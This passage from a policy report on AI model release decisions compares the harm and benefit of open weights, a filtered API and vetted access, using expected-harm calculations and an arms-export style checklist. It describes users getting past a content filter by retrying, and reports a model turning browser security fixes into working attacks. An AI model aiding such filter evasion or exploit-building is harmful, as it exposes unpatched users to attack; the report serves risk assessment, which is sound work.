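The company should tie the second step to the rival's actual release, not to a date. If it published after six months and the rival was three months late, those three months would add about one incident, or $100 million of harm, for about $12.5 million of extra benefit. The company must also test whether the rival's model is comparable. Two developers must not each count the other's plans as the substitute, because both could then publish on the same day and claim to have added no harm.

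The delay does more good if defenders use it. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

*P* = μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ<sub>S</sub> is again the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95 a year), a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ<sub>S</sub> = 4), even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time.

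Publishing a security fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts computers that don't yet have the fix at risk. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A company that counts on a head start should therefore measure how many computers have the fix rather than how many flaws its partners have found.

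### How wrong the inputs could be

In the original comparison, open weights add $198 million of harm and $50 million of benefit. If the number of malicious users, their chance of causing an incident, or the cost of each incident were a quarter of the assumed figure on every route, the added harm would fall just below the added benefit and the company would approve open weights.

Real estimates are easily that uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate in two ways how often a model completes a whole attack on a company network. Tests on a range give 60%, while multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%, about seven times lower. They say they have not resolved the difference. The refusal under the 10% threshold is more robust, since the expected number of added incidents would have to be 19 times lower to reverse it.

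The API's filter misses 2% of harmful requests, but more than 2% of harmful users can get through it because they can try again. If each user makes ten independent attempts, about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) get through at least once. That raises the chance of an added incident to about 17%, so a company with the 10% threshold would have to refuse the API too, unless it bans users after the first few attempts.

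Anterola and colleagues are even more pessimistic about filters. They calculate that open weights cause only about three and a half times as much harm as a filtered API, compared with 100 times in the invented case. They chose these factors themselves and call them targets for an audit. If they are right, the invented API would cause about $58 million of harm and moving to open weights would add $142 million, so the comparison would still favour the API.

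They also assume that vetting works far better against amateurs than against states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers. The two malicious users in the vetted programme may therefore be unusually skilled. If each had a 10% chance of causing an incident instead of 1%, vetted access would add $5 million of expected harm, more than the API would.

A single best guess can hide disagreement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instead ask experts for ranges and combine them in many simulated cases. Suppose half the experts expect 0.2 added incidents from open weights and half expect 3.8. The average is still 2 and the expected harm is still $200 million, but the chance of at least one incident falls from 86% to 58%. The company would refuse either way, but in a closer case the spread of opinion could determine whether a release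 passed the threshold.

### A one-page record

A developer could record the whole assessment on one page before it decides. Control Arms' *Indicator checklist for compliance with ATT Arts 6 & 7* (2026) does a similar job for arms exports. The last column shows the record for the invented model's API release, again with made-up details.

| Field | What the developer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
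| Item | Model version, tools and release route | Version 1.0 with code execution; API for 12 months |
| Recipients | Who can use it, and who might misuse it | Anyone with a verified account; about 200 malicious users |
| Prohibitions | Findings that rule out release whatever the benefit | No release if outside testers can reliably bypass the safeguards; they could not |
| Evidence | Tests, past misuse and important gaps | Two outside tests and last year's misuse log; poor evidence on the number of attackers |
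| Substitutes | Other models tested on the same dangerous tasks | None now; one expected in six months, possibly in one |
| Diversion | How the model, accounts or outputs could reach others | Resold accounts, stolen passwords, distillation |
| Conditions | Each safeguard and who can enforce it after release | Filters, monitoring and account closure, all run by the company |
| Residual risk | Chance and size of each added harm, with a range | 2% chance of a serious incident, up to 17% if users can keep trying; $2 million to $18 million |
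| Refusal rule | The limit, set before the results arrive | Refuse at 10%, or if a narrower route avoids more harm than the benefit it gives up |
| Decision-maker | A named person, and any written dissent | Chief executive; the head of security wanted a lower limit on attempts |
| Triggers for reassessment | Events and a fixed date | Rival release, public jailbreak, confirmed serious misuse; otherwise three months |

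The top of the residual risk range is above the refusal limit, a problem that a one-line announcement would leave out. Before opening the API, the company should therefore show that it can stop repeated attempts.

Arms officials' practice is a useful guide to the first two fields. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation found that states mostly assess the destination country's general record together with the particular equipment, end user and expected use. A developer should likewise avoid approving "the model" in general, because the same weights can do much more with a web browser and permission to run code than in a chat window.

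The evidence should come from the whole company. Control Arms argues that a treaty member is responsible for information held anywhere in its government, so a licensing office cannot claim not to know about a UN report that the country's diplomats discussed. If an AI company's sales staff know that a customer resells accounts, the safety team's record should include that.

A general ranking of models is not enough to judge whether a substitute is available. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the leading models in cyber capability, so a developer that had relied on general scores to count Kimi K3 as an equivalent would have understated the risk added by its own model.

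The entry on conditions changes most between routes. For open weights, the company should cross out every safeguard that depends on its own computers and then recalculate the residual risk. These safeguards include the filter updates and shutdowns that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists.

Commey suggests further reasons to reopen a decision, including when a model becomes much cheaper to run or promised protections aren't delivered. Tse and colleagues would repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, tools or release route changed materially. After an open-weight release, the company can only warn defenders, ask hosting sites to remove dangerous versions and hold back the next model, so it needs to look for these triggers before it publishes.
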